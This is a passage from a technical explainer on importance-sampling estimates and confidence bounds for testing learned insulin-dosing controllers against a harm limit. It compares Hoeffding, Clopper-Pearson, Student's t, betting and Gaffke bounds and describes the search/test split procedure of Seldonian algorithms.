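where m_c is the harm the model predicts under the candidate and m_a is the harm it predicts for the dose the patient actually took. Suppose the model wrongly predicts hypoglycaemia after 3% of low doses and 8% of high doses. Its prediction for the candidate with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 is 4.0%. On low-dose days, which make up half the records, the true rate is 1 point below the prediction, and the weight of 1.6 turns this into a correction of −0.8 points. On high-dose days the true rate is 2 points above the prediction, which adds 0.4 points. The result is 3.6%, the right answer from a wrong model.

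Jiang and Li extended this estimator from single decisions to sequences. It stays unbiased only if the data used to fit the model are separate from the data used for the estimate, so the user has fewer days for each. Even with a perfect model, it removes only the noise from the random choice of action and leaves the noise in the outcomes. In the two-dose example, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether a low occurs after a given dose, so a perfect model would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%. A model is more useful when the glucose reading and the meal predict much of the day's harm score, or when the episode contains many decisions.

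### Drawing the settings once a day

None of these changes solves a more basic problem with insulin calculators. A calculator with fixed settings always gives the same dose for the same reading and meal. Every other dose has probability zero under the baseline, so a candidate with different settings has no valid weights.

Thomas and colleagues therefore treat a controller as a distribution over settings. Each morning the software draws one pair of CR and CF values from a range, and the patient uses that pair all day. The draw is the only random choice the controller makes, so each day has a single weight, which is the pair's probability density under the candidate's distribution divided by its density under the baseline's. If this ratio is at most 2, it stays at most 2 however many meals the patient eats. The estimate treats thirty days as thirty separate episodes and averages their weighted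 harms instead of multiplying their weights.

The patient has to accept settings that change from day to day, and some of them will be worse than the current ones. In the simulations in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) drew CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. They chose this range after examining many pairs in the simulator, but it includes settings close to CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the pair that led to frequent hypoglycaemia. With a real patient, a doctor would have to judge every pair in the range acceptable before the first draw.

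The candidate is also a range, and the test applies to its average harm over that range. Suppose a candidate that draws CR from between 10 and 11 passes the test. If a doctor then fixes CR at 10 for simplicity, the resulting controller is untested, and its harm could exceed the limit.

### When the candidate uses only part of the range

A promising candidate often keeps only the better-performing part of the baseline's range. Suppose the baseline draws CR evenly from 8.5 to 11, and the candidate draws it evenly from 10.375 to 11, with CF unchanged. The candidate's range is a quarter as wide, so its density within that range is four times as high. Ordinary importance sampling therefore gives a weight of 4 to days whose CR falls inside the candidate's range and 0 to all other days.

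Out of 40 recorded days, about 10 should fall inside. If 13 do, and each has a harm score of 5, the ordinary estimate is 13 × 4 × 5 / 40 = 6.5. If only 7 do, the estimate is 3.5. Yet every relevant day had a score of 5. Thomas and Brunskill's estimator for *unequal support* corrects this. **Support** means the set of settings or actions that a controller uses with non-zero probability. Their estimate is

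(c / k) · Σ wᵢ · hᵢ

where c is the probability that a draw from the baseline's distribution falls inside the candidate's range, here 1/4, and k is the number of recorded days that did fall inside. Multiplying the weight of 4 by c gives 1, so the estimate is the plain average of the days inside the range: 5 in both cases. Thomas and Brunskill prove that replacing c with the observed share k/n turns their formula back into the ordinary one. In effect, the ordinary method uses a noisy estimate of a number that the user already knows.

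In one artificial example with c = 1/4, 50 samples and a true average of 10, the mean squared error was about 6.08 for the ordinary estimator and 0.086 for the new one. The ordinary estimator does slightly better in a few cases, mainly when the true average is close to zero and the two ranges are not very different.

Thomas and Brunskill then tried both estimators on the simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The candidates drew more often from the upper end of the CR range, so the weights inside the range were not exactly one. After multiplication by c, they ran from about 0.7 to 1.2. For each candidate, the researchers simulated 2,433 sets of 30 days. They estimated the average reward, but the calculation for a harm measure is the same. For the narrowest candidates, the variance of the ordinary estimate approached 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24. The best and worst settings in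 the baseline's range differed by only about 0.06, so the typical error was about four times that difference. The new estimator had a much lower variance.

The self-normalised estimator performed almost as well as the new one in this test, and the two are identical when both distributions are even. The new estimator's advantage is that it is unbiased whenever at least one recorded day falls inside the candidate's range, so standard confidence bounds apply to it. At c = 1/4, these bounds can be about half as wide as those for the ordinary estimator.

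With c = 1/4, the chance that no day falls inside is about 5.6% after 10 days and 0.02% after 30. Thomas and Brunskill define the estimate as zero in that case. This would be dangerous for a harm measure, because a candidate with no relevant data would appear harmless. The insulin algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses this estimator for each of its 27 candidate ranges, but it rejects any candidate with no relevant data.

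The estimator adds no information about the candidate's range beyond what the old records contain. At c = 1/4, a month of records has only seven or eight relevant days. Narrowing two settings at once quickly reduces the number of relevant days, since halving the ranges of both CR and CF also leaves a quarter of them.

### What the log must contain

All these methods depend on what the software stored at the time, starting with the action the patient actually took. If the calculator recommends 10 units and the patient injects 8, a weight based on doses requires the 8 and the probability that this calculator and this patient together would arrive at 8. Nobody knows that probability. Drawing the settings once a day makes this easier because the weight then depends only on the draw, and the patient's changes count as part of the day's events, like meals. The estimate remains valid as long as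 the patient would override the candidate in the same way.

The log must also contain the probability, or for CR and CF the density, that the baseline gave each action it took. If the baseline changed during the recording period, each episode needs the probabilities from the version in use that day. Theocharous and colleagues therefore label each user's history with the policy that produced it. Small errors in these probabilities compound because an episode's weight is the product of its ratios, one per decision. If every ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a three-decision day is 33% too high, and the weight of a 90-decision month is more than 5,000 times its correct value.

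In each situation, the baseline must also have had a non-zero probability of taking every action that the candidate might take. Otherwise, a candidate can look safe because its most dangerous action is absent from the records. Suppose a candidate gives the low dose with probability 0.7, the high dose with 0.2 and a very high dose with 0.1. The baseline never gave the very high dose, which leads to hypoglycaemia half the time. The candidate's true rate of hypoglycaemia is 1.4% + 2% + 5% = 8.4%, but the estimate is 3.4% because the last term is missing.

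Scoring the harmless days instead makes the estimate of harm too high rather than too low, which is the safer error. If a day without hypoglycaemia scores 1, the missing dose lowers the estimated share of harmless days to 86.6%, which implies hypoglycaemia on 13.4% of days. A simple check is whether the average weight is close to 1. Here it would be about 0.9, because a tenth of the candidate's behaviour has no counterpart in the records. The check is unreliable over long episodes, because the average weight becomes very noisy.

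In their advertising work, Theocharous and colleagues took their test data from users who received randomly chosen offers, which ensures that every available offer appears in the data. Nobody could choose insulin doses at random, so an existing insulin controller can vary its doses only within a range that is already acceptable. Candidate controllers that dose outside that range need another source of evidence.

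The requirement that is hardest to check is that the log must include every factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a patient exercises on half of all days, and the log does not record exercise. Hypoglycaemia occurs at these rates:

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Rest day | 1% | 4% |
| Exercise day | 10% | 30% |

The patient sensibly takes the low dose on 90% of exercise days and 10% of rest days. Overall the two doses are equally common, so an analyst who does not know about the exercise would assume a probability of 0.5 for each. In the records, hypoglycaemia occurs on 9.1% of low-dose days and 6.6% of high-dose days, so the high dose looks safer.

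A candidate that gives the high dose with probability 0.8 every day then has an estimated rate of 7.1%, compared with 7.9% under the baseline. Its true rate is 14.7%, because it gives high doses on exercise days too. More data would only bring the estimate closer to 7.1%. If the log recorded exercise, the analyst could correct the estimate by using the right probabilities for each kind of day. A high dose on an exercise day would then have a weight of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 instead of 1.6. Random draws made by software avoid the problem even without that record, because they cannot depend on whether the patient plans to exercise.

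### What ordinary clinical records lack

Hospital records are far more plentiful than records from software that draws its settings at random. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents a public data set of 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 patients in intensive care. The decisions concern continuous infusion into a vein, not mealtime injections. The researchers offer the data for training and comparing learning algorithms, not for safety guarantees. They prepared the data carefully, so its gaps are a fair indication of what even good clinical data lack.

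The hospital recorded when someone changed the infusion, but not when a clinician looked at a glucose reading and decided to leave the infusion alone, so Frost and Harris had to infer these decisions. They treated every glucose measurement as a decision point and compared insulin rates from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or to shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. A change of less than 0.25 units an hour counted as no action. A nurse who responded after 40 minutes could therefore be counted as having decided to do nothing. Frost and Harris also removed decisions that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units an hour, so the data contain no evidence about the largest changes.

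The records also don't give the probability of each dose, because clinicians do not choose doses at random with known probabilities. Frost and Harris trained a neural network to imitate the clinicians. They measured its accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random case where the clinicians took an action than to a random case where they did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.94 for stopping the infusion and 0.82 for doing nothing. Its error in the size of dose changes averaged 0.61 units an hour.

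These are good results for imitation, but importance weights depend on the probabilities themselves. Halving every probability the network gives to an increase in the dose would leave the AUROC for that action unchanged but double the corresponding weights. A model that ranks situations very well can therefore still produce badly wrong estimates of harm.

The data set includes 140 kinds of measurement and treatment, but Frost and Harris warn that clinicians may have responded to bedside observations that nobody recorded. A patient who looks unwell may receive a different dose and also face a different risk, like the exercising patient above. Episodes are also long. The median episode has 17 decisions, so a ratio of up to 2 at each would allow a weight of up to 131,072. Frost and Harris instead used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model to predict the total future reward under a new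 policy. This method does not need the clinicians' probabilities, but they acknowledge that it can go wrong when the policy takes actions that are rare in the data.

### Estimating the missing probabilities

An analyst can estimate the baseline's probabilities from the records and use them in the weights. This is sometimes harmless or even helpful. If software chose between two doses with probability 0.5 each, using the observed share of each dose instead of 0.5 removes some chance variation, much as the estimator for unequal support does. The bias is small when each dose appears often.

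When the records come from clinicians' decisions, the analyst has to model their behaviour, and the model's errors carry over into the weights. Suppose clinicians raised the dose in 5% of similar situations, the model's estimate is 10%, and a candidate controller would raise it in 50%. The correct weight is 10, but the analyst uses 5, so any harm that followed an increase counts half as much as it should.

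The confidence bound does not account for this error, because δ covers only unlucky samples. If the weights are wrong, a harmful candidate may pass far more often than δ allows, even if the bound is exact. More records normally improve the approximation in Student's t-test, but they correct the estimated probabilities only if the model can represent how the clinicians behaved and the log contains everything they responded to.

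Doubly robust estimation gets its name from the partial protection it offers when both the weights and the harm model are estimated from data. Jiang and Li explain that the estimate is then unbiased in the limit of large samples if either one has the right form. This gives no assurance for the sample at hand, and an unrecorded factor such as exercise can make both models wrong. A guarantee at a stated δ therefore needs probabilities that the software recorded when it made each choice.

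## Turning the estimate into an upper bound

The safety test compares the harm limit with an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average harm. The true average exceeds this bound in at most a fraction δ of possible data sets. Several methods can compute the bound, and their results on the same records can differ by more than a factor of three.

### One candidate and 180 days

Suppose a patient has 180 logged days. The baseline drew its settings evenly from a range, and the only candidate draws them evenly from a quarter of that range. The harm measure is 1 for a day with hypoglycaemia and 0 for any other day, and δ is 0.05. About 45 of the days should have settings in the candidate's range. Suppose exactly 45 do, and 2 of those days had hypoglycaemia.

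Ordinary importance weighting counts all 180 days. The 45 days inside the range have a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 0, so the estimate is 2 × 4 / 180, or 4.4%. The estimator of Thomas and Brunskill drops the 135 days outside the range and gives each remaining day a weight of 1, so the estimate is 2 / 45, also 4.4%. Although the two estimates are equal, their upper bounds may differ.

### Bounds that use only the range

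*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the simplest bound:

U = average + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of days and b is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of one day's weighted harm. The days must be independent and b must be known, but the harm can have any distribution between those two values. With all 180 days, b is 4 and the added term is 4 × √(2.996 / 360) = 0.365, so the bound is 40.9%. With the 45 days inside the range, b is 1 and the added term is √(2.996 / 90) = 0.182, so the bound is 22.7%.

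Hoeffding's bound is wide because it allows for the most variable data the range permits, in which half the days have the maximum harm and half have none. Hypoglycaemia on 4% of days varies much less. An *empirical Bernstein* bound takes advantage of this by estimating the variance, V, from the data:

U = average + √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For the 45 days, V is 0.043, the two added terms are 0.084 and 0.196, and the bound is 32.4%. The last term, which accounts for not knowing the true variance, makes this bound worse than Hoeffding's, but that term shrinks faster than the other as days accumulate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) that empirical Bernstein bounds do better than Hoeffding's when the variance is low and the sample is large. At this rate of harm, the sample is large enough after about 170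 days inside the candidate's range.

Both formulas require a known maximum. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites a classical result that no useful test of an average exists for data without any such restriction. A tiny chance of an enormous value can change the average greatly while leaving almost every sample looking the same.

The maximum matters most for severity scores. In the insulin experiments, with a reading every three minutes and glucose that cannot fall below 36 mg/dL, the worst possible day scores about 1,540 points, while two hours at 60 mg/dL scores 57. Hoeffding's inequality would add 280 points to a 45-day average. A user who wants an exact bound could cap each day's score at 100 points, which reduces the added term to 18. The guarantee then covers the capped score, which treats all days above 100 points as equally bad.

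### Clopper-Pearson for yes/no harms

When each day is simply harmful or harmless and all weights are equal, the number of harmful days follows the binomial distribution, the one that describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. The *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound is the rate U at which x or fewer harmful days in n would have a probability of exactly δ:

Pr( x or fewer harmful days in n, if the true rate is U ) = δ

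U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which spreadsheets and statistical packages can compute. Published formulas often use δ/2 because they are for two-sided intervals, but a safety test needs only the upper side. For 2 harmful days in 45, the bound is 13.3%. If the true rate were 13.3%, a patient would have two or fewer harmful days in 45 only 5% of the time.

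With no harmful days, the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.05, this gives 6.4% for 45 days and can be approximated by 3/n.

Clopper-Pearson also works with the ordinary weights in this example, because each day's weighted harm is either 0 or 4. The bound for 2 days in 180 is 3.46%, and multiplying by 4 gives 13.8%. Dropping the days outside the range lowers this bound by only half a percentage point, compared with 18 points for Hoeffding's. Most of the extra looseness in Hoeffding's bound with ordinary weights therefore came from the inequality, and the records were nearly as informative either way.

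If the weights inside the range differ from day to day, the weighted harm takes more than two values and Clopper-Pearson no longer applies.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

The bound in the insulin experiments comes from *Student's t-test*:

U = average + t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the daily values and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 45 days, s is 0.208 and t is 1.68, so the bound is 4.4% + 1.68 × 3.1%, or 9.7%. It needs no maximum. It assumes instead that the sample average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples and can be badly wrong for small ones.

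The *bootstrap* replaces this assumption with simulation. The computer draws 45 days at random from the 45 recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and computes their average. It repeats this thousands of times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the averages do not exceed, here 4 harmful days in 45, or 8.9%. A refinement called BCa corrects for bias and skew. The bootstrap is also approximate, because it treats the recorded days as the whole population.

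Suppose the harm limit is 10% of days. The t-test gives an upper bound of 9.7% and passes the candidate, while Clopper-Pearson gives 13.3% and rejects it. A candidate whose true rate is just above 10% should pass at most 5% of the time, but the t-test passes it whenever it has two or fewer harmful days in 45, which happens 16% of the time. The t-test's actual risk of passing such a candidate is therefore about three times the δ the user chose.

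Clopper-Pearson errs toward caution instead. One harmful day gives a bound of 10.1%, so the candidate passes only with no harmful days, which happens 0.9% of the time. The method is this cautious partly because it counts in whole days, and it will also reject many safe candidates.

### When no harmful day appears

If none of the 45 days was harmful, every value and the standard deviation are 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly 0. The bootstrap gives the same bound because every resample contains only harmless days. A candidate with this record therefore passes even the strictest harm limit.

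Suppose the limit is 1% of days and the candidate's true rate is 2%. The chance of seeing no harmful days in 45 is 40%, so the t-test returns this candidate 40% of the time, even though δ is nominally 5%. This happens more often with rarer harms, and the gravest harms tend to be rare.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, measured the problem for data with three possible values (0, ½ and 1). He listed every possible outcome for 3,321 distributions and calculated how often each two-sided 95% interval contained the true average. In the worst case, the t interval contained it 6% of the time with 5 observations, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. One would expect these figures if one observation in 80 differs from the rest. Thirty observations then have a 69% chance of being identical, in which case the interval shrinks to a single wrong value.

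Refusing a t-test result when the sample has no harmful days avoids the absurd bound of zero, but it does not fix the error at two harmful days in 45. For a yes/no harm with equal weights, there is little reason to use the t-test, because Clopper-Pearson is just as easy to compute.

### Betting-based bounds

Newer methods extend the exactness of Clopper-Pearson to harm measures with many possible values. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed one family from the idea of a bet. To test whether the true average harm could be as high as m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that it is lower. Each day multiplies the money by

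1 + λ · (m − h)

where h is that day's harm, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the stake. The gambler must choose λ before seeing the day's outcome, and λ can be at most 1 / (1 − m), so that the money never falls below zero. If the true average is m or higher, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of finishing with 20 units or more. In general the threshold is 1/δ. If the money does reach 20, the user rules out m, and the upper bound is the point above which every m is ruled out.

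With λ fixed at 0.8 and m = 20%, each harmless day multiplies the gambler's money by 1.16 and each harmful day by 0.36. After 43 harmless and 2 harmful days, the gambler has about 77 units, so 20% is ruled out. With m = 15%, the factors are 1.12 and 0.32 and the final sum is 13.4, so 15% remains possible. The upper bound, which separates the rates ruled out from those still possible, is 16.1%. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes, such bounds have no simple formula, so a computer has to search for them.

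The choice of stakes determines how tight the bound is. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the stakes as the data come in. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026), Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas use stakes that shrink as the money approaches the threshold and grow as the remaining days run out. They prove that, for independent data, the resulting interval becomes as narrow as the usual normal interval in large samples. In their simulations, it was narrower than the STaR-Bets interval once the sample was large enough.

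There is also a version with a random threshold, which is tighter still. This is awkward for a safety test, because the same records could pass with one draw of the threshold and fail with the next. Anyone who uses this version must draw the threshold once, before seeing the result, and keep it.

Betting bounds require the expected harm to stay the same whatever happened before, but the variability of the harm may change, so the days need not be independent. This helps less than it seems to for insulin, because if a low today makes a low tomorrow more likely, the expected harm changes and the condition fails.

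### Gaffke's bound

Another exact bound comes from a test that the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 but could not prove valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, studied the resulting interval and conjectured that it holds for all bounded data and every sample size. Thomas, one of the designers of the Seldonian framework, and Vlassis proved Gaffke's conjecture in 2026, according to Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*.

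To compute the upper bound, the user adds one artificial day with the maximum possible harm to the n recorded days, which prevents the bound from falling to zero when every recorded day was harmless. The computer divides a weight of 1 at random among the n + 1 days, with every division equally likely, and calculates the weighted average harm. It repeats this many times, and the bound is the value that a share 1 − δ of these averages do not exceed. For yes/no data, the result is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound. Abraham's software computes the general case in less than a millisecond without simulation.

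Ming and colleagues prove that this interval also becomes as narrow as the normal one in large samples. "Inadmissible" in their title means that another valid test is never worse and sometimes better, but they have not been able to use that improvement to get a generally tighter interval.

Gaffke's bound requires the days to be independent and to have the same average harm. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that when the averages differ, a lower bound is guaranteed only for the largest average. By the same reasoning, an upper bound is guaranteed only for the smallest, so it does not protect a patient whose risk rises during the recording period.

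The table gives all the bounds for the 45 days inside the candidate's range. "Exact" means valid at any sample size, provided the range is known and the days are independent.

| Bound | Exact? | 2 harmful days in 45 | 0 harmful days in 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | 32.4% | 19.6% |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Betting, stake fixed at 0.8 | Yes | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson (same as Gaffke here) | Yes | 13.3% | 6.4% |
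| Student's t | No | 9.7% | 0% |
| Bootstrap, simple version | No | 8.9% | 0% |

### Why the insulin algorithm used the t-test

Thomas and colleagues could have made the insulin algorithm Seldonian by using an exact bound. They chose the t-test instead, which needs less data but makes the algorithm only quasi-Seldonian. They note that medical research routinely relies on the t-test and the bootstrap, even when the stakes are high. They ask designers of quasi-Seldonian algorithms to state their assumptions clearly, because users may not know which ones are false.

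In their synthetic hiring example, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while the version with the t-test needed about 1,500. The Hoeffding version never returned a solution that broke the limit. The t-test version did so less often than δ allowed, even though the t-test bound is only approximate.

This was a strong argument in 2017, but it compares the t-test with one of the widest exact bounds. In Abraham's comparison, the Gaffke interval was on average 5 to 7% wider than the t interval for samples of 5, 10 and 30, and its coverage never fell below the stated confidence level. Hoeffding's interval was 87% wider than the t interval at a sample size of 30. For independent data with a known maximum, a designer today can get an exact bound with modestly more data. The gap is larger for rare harms, as the 45 days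 show, because the t-test's interval is then too narrow to provide its stated confidence.

The t-test still has an advantage when the maximum is unknown or so large that every exact bound is useless, but its assumption is also least reliable in those cases.

### When the large weights are missing

A sample can also lack the rare days with large importance weights. Suppose the baseline gives a very high dose on 1% of days and a normal dose on the rest, and a candidate would give the very high dose on 20%. Hypoglycaemia follows 40% of very high doses and 2% of normal ones. The candidate's true hypoglycaemia rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2%, or 9.6%. The weights are 20 for a very high dose and about 0.81 for a normal one.

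Under the baseline, a very high dose followed by hypoglycaemia occurs on only 0.4% of days, and 49% of 180-day records contain no such day. A typical record without one has 4 harmful days, all after normal doses. It gives an estimate of 1.8% and a t-test bound of 3.3%, about a third of the true rate. With a harm limit of 5%, this candidate would pass about 45% of the time. Checking that the average weight is close to 1 would not always catch the problem, because the record may contain very high doses that did no harm.

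The t-test fails here because it estimates the variance from the same weighted sample, as Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) argue in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*. When the sample is missing the large values, the average and the standard deviation are both too low, and both errors lower the upper bound.

Tests on rewards can give a misleading impression of the t-test because its errors partly cancel in a lower bound. Theocharous and colleagues computed lower bounds from simulated data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted rewards, using 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout. For an upper bound on harm with the same long tail, the t-test's error rate will instead exceed δ in small samples.

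Exact bounds remain valid when large weights are missing from the record, but they are very loose. Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 20 adds 1.82 to the estimate, or 182 percentage points. Even after 180 days without any harm, any bound that relies only on independence and the range must be at least 33%, because a weighted harm of 20 with a daily probability of 1.65% would be absent from 5% of 180-day records.

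Metelli and colleagues propose a bound for cases where the largest weight is enormous or has no limit. They state it as a lower bound on reward. The matching upper bound on harm is

U = average + H · √( (1 − δ) · D / (δ · n) )

where H is the maximum harm and D is the average squared weight under the baseline. In this example D is about 4.6 and the added term is 0.70. That beats Hoeffding's 1.82 but is still far too wide to be of use. For the earlier candidate, with a quarter of the range, the added term is 0.65, compared with 0.365 for Hoeffding's. The better remedy is to prevent large weights when designing the baseline's range and the candidates.

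### Truncated weights and the direction of each bound

Truncation, a common way to limit large weights, replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Metelli and colleagues note that the 2015 method for policy improvement relied on an inequality for truncated weights. That method protected against low rewards, and applying it unchanged to harm can invalidate the safety test.

Truncation can only lower a weighted value that is zero or positive. A truncated estimate of a non-negative reward is therefore too low on average, so a lower bound on that average is also a lower bound on the true reward, though it may be too cautious.

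A truncated estimate of harm is also too low on average, which is dangerous here because the upper bound can fall below the true rate. In the example with the very high dose, capping the weights at 5 gives an average estimate of 0.01 × 40% × 5 + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%, when the true rate is 9.6%. More data would bring the bound closer to 3.6%. An exact inequality does not help, because it bounds the average of the truncated estimate rather than the true rate.

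The user can still truncate if the score counts harmless days. With the same cap, the estimate of the harmless share averages 0.01 × 60% × 5 + 0.8 × 98%, or 81.4%, which is below the true share of 90.4%. One minus a lower bound on the harmless share is therefore a valid upper bound on harm. As data accumulate, this upper bound tends towards 18.6%, the same result as assuming the maximum harm for all the weight that the cap removed.

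Thomas and colleagues record harm as a negative reward, so their lower bound on the reward is an upper bound on harm. Truncation is also unsafe here, even though the reward is bounded from below, because it makes a negative reward look less negative.

| Quantity | Bound the test needs | Effect of truncating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's harm, zero or positive | Upper | Unsafe |
| Candidate's harm as a negative reward | Lower | Unsafe |
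| Candidate's share of harmless days | Lower | Safe but cautious |
| Baseline's own harm, if it sets the limit | Lower | None, as all weights are 1 |

The last row applies when the limit is the baseline's average and the user has to estimate it. The candidate passes if its upper bound is no higher than the baseline's lower bound, where δ is split between the two bounds.

Each method can also give a lower bound. With Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Student's t, the user subtracts the extra terms instead of adding them. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the rate at which x or more harmful days would have probability δ. Gaffke's lower bound adds an artificial day with the least possible harm. In the betting method, the gambler bets that the average is higher than m, with a factor of 1 + λ · (h − m).

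## Choosing a candidate and testing it

A confidence bound at δ = 0.05 is wrong for at most one data set in twenty, provided that the user chose the candidate before looking at the data. A learning system instead searches the data for a controller that seems to do well, and the one it finds may have done well partly by luck. The user has to design the test so that this luck cannot help the candidate pass.

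### Why the same data cannot do both jobs

Suppose a patient's baseline controller is already the safest one available, and a program tests 27 candidates that all slightly exceed the harm limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

and whenever that happens, the program returns a harmful controller. Candidates often share many recorded days, so their results tend to agree and the true figure is usually lower. But the only general bound is the sum of the individual error rates, or 1 if that is smaller. Even with just two candidates, as Theocharous and colleagues point out, the error rate can be as high as 2δ.

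Testing only the best-looking candidate does not solve the problem if the test reuses the data used to choose it. Suppose each of the 27 candidates causes hypoglycaemia on 10% of days and has its own 45 days of records. Each has a 5% chance of showing at most one harmful day, so the chance that at least one of the 27 does is about 77%. Testing that candidate on the same 45 days would give an estimated rate of about 2% or less, although it would still cause hypoglycaemia on about 10% of new days.

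Thomas and colleagues considered letting an algorithm return any controller that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ. They rejected this rule because its chance of returning a harmful controller can reach δ times the number of controllers. A search over all values of CR and CF covers infinitely many controllers, so the rule gives no protection in that case.

### The split procedure

The usual solution comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, in which Thomas and colleagues set part of the data aside for a single test in 2015. Their method protected a minimum average reward. With a harm limit in its place, the procedure is:

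```
Given: recorded episodes, harm limit L, delta

1. Divide the episodes at random into a search set and a test set.

2. For each controller under consideration, compute from the search set:
       P = its estimated performance
       B = a cautious prediction of the upper bound on its harm
           that the test set will give
   If any controllers have B ≤ L:
       candidate = the one among them with the highest P
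   Otherwise:
       candidate = the controller with the lowest B

3. Compute once, from the test set:
       U = the upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm

4. If U ≤ L, return the candidate.
   Otherwise, return No Solution Found and keep the baseline.
```

The procedure returns a controller whose true harm is above L only if U is at or below L, and therefore below the true harm. If the bound is valid, U is below the true harm with probability at most δ. This holds for any candidate the search might produce, because the test set had no influence on the choice of candidate.

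The search can therefore use any method, including a simulator, a penalty on harm or a doctor's hunch. Mistakes in the search lead to worse controllers or make No Solution Found a more frequent result, but they don't raise the risk above δ. Theocharous and colleagues, who describe the 2015 method in detail, estimate P with self-normalised importance weights, whose bias can't affect the guarantee.

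If no controller has B ≤ L, the user can also stop after step 2 without opening the test set. The decision then depends only on the search set, so the test set remains valid for a later candidate.

When the data cover many people, all of one person's episodes should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the search may find a controller that suits the people in the test set. Theocharous and colleagues followed this rule with website visitors.

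The 2015 method came in three versions. The version with an exact bound was called "safe", and those with Student's t-test or the bootstrap were called "semi-safe", an earlier term for "quasi-Seldonian". The method was tested on a 4 × 4 grid world, the standard "mountain car" control problem and a digital marketing task with real data.

### Predicting which candidates will pass

A candidate that fails the test is of no use, so the search should look for one that will probably pass. The general algorithm of Thomas and colleagues computes the predicted bound as

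B = m + 2 · t · s / √n

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the candidate's harm in the search set, and t is the same multiplier as in the t-test. The number n is the size of the test set, because B predicts a bound that the procedure will compute there.

The factor of 2 makes the prediction cautious. Suppose m and s equal the candidate's true values and B is exactly at the limit. Without the factor, the candidate would pass only if its test-set average were no higher than its true average, which happens about 50% of the time. With the factor, the test-set average can exceed the true average by the full width of the bound, so the candidate passes about 95% of the time at δ = 0.05. The real chance is lower because m is an estimate, and the search tends to favour candidates whose estimates are too optimistic.

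Suppose a patient has 180 recorded days, with 36 used for the search and 144 for the test. A candidate that uses a quarter of the baseline's range has about 9 relevant days in the search set and 36 in the test set. The harm limit is an average of 20 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. One candidate averages 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 20. Its B is 23.3, so the search rejects it, although the t-test would probably give an upper bound of about 17.6 minutes. Another candidate averages 8 minutes with a standard deviation of 18. Its B is 18.1, so it remains eligible.

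With Hoeffding's inequality, the preprint's algorithm multiplies the added term by √2 instead of 2. This factor does not affect the guarantee. If the factor is too small, the search often chooses candidates that fail the test, and if it is too large, the search rejects good candidates and chooses more conservative ones.

Even a cautious prediction can fail when the search set is small. Theocharous and colleagues report that the search then tends to find a policy that it predicts will pass easily but that fails the test. This is overfitting, in which a learner adapts to the accidents of its data. Their remedy is to keep the candidate close to the baseline by mixing the two:

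new probability = α · (candidate's probability) + (1 − α) · (baseline's probability)

With α = 0.5, an action that the baseline chooses with probability 0.4 must have a new probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This also limits the importance weight for that action to 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, compared with 2.5 for an unrestricted candidate.

The method chooses α by cross-validation within the search set. It divides the set into up to 20 parts, optimises a policy on all but one, scores the policy on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. It then selects the α with the best average score. This takes more computing time and helps little when data are plentiful.

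### How much data to set aside

The 2015 method and the preprint's regression algorithms use 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. The Seldonian Toolkit defaults to 40% for the search and 60% for the test. No split is best for every problem, because a larger search set helps find a good candidate and a larger test set helps it pass.

The width of a t-test bound is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so testing on 80% of the data makes the bound about 12% wider than testing on all of it, and testing on half makes it 41% wider. An 80% test share leaves 20% of the data for the search, which makes the search's estimates 2.2 times as noisy as they would be with all the data, compared with 1.4 times for half.

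A 20/80 split therefore makes sense when the choice is easy, such as when only two settings need adjusting and nearby settings give similar results. If there are many settings to adjust or little is known about which changes help, the search needs more than 20% of the data. With very large data sets, the number of test episodes matters more than their share of the data, and a few thousand may be enough.

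### Testing a short list on all the data

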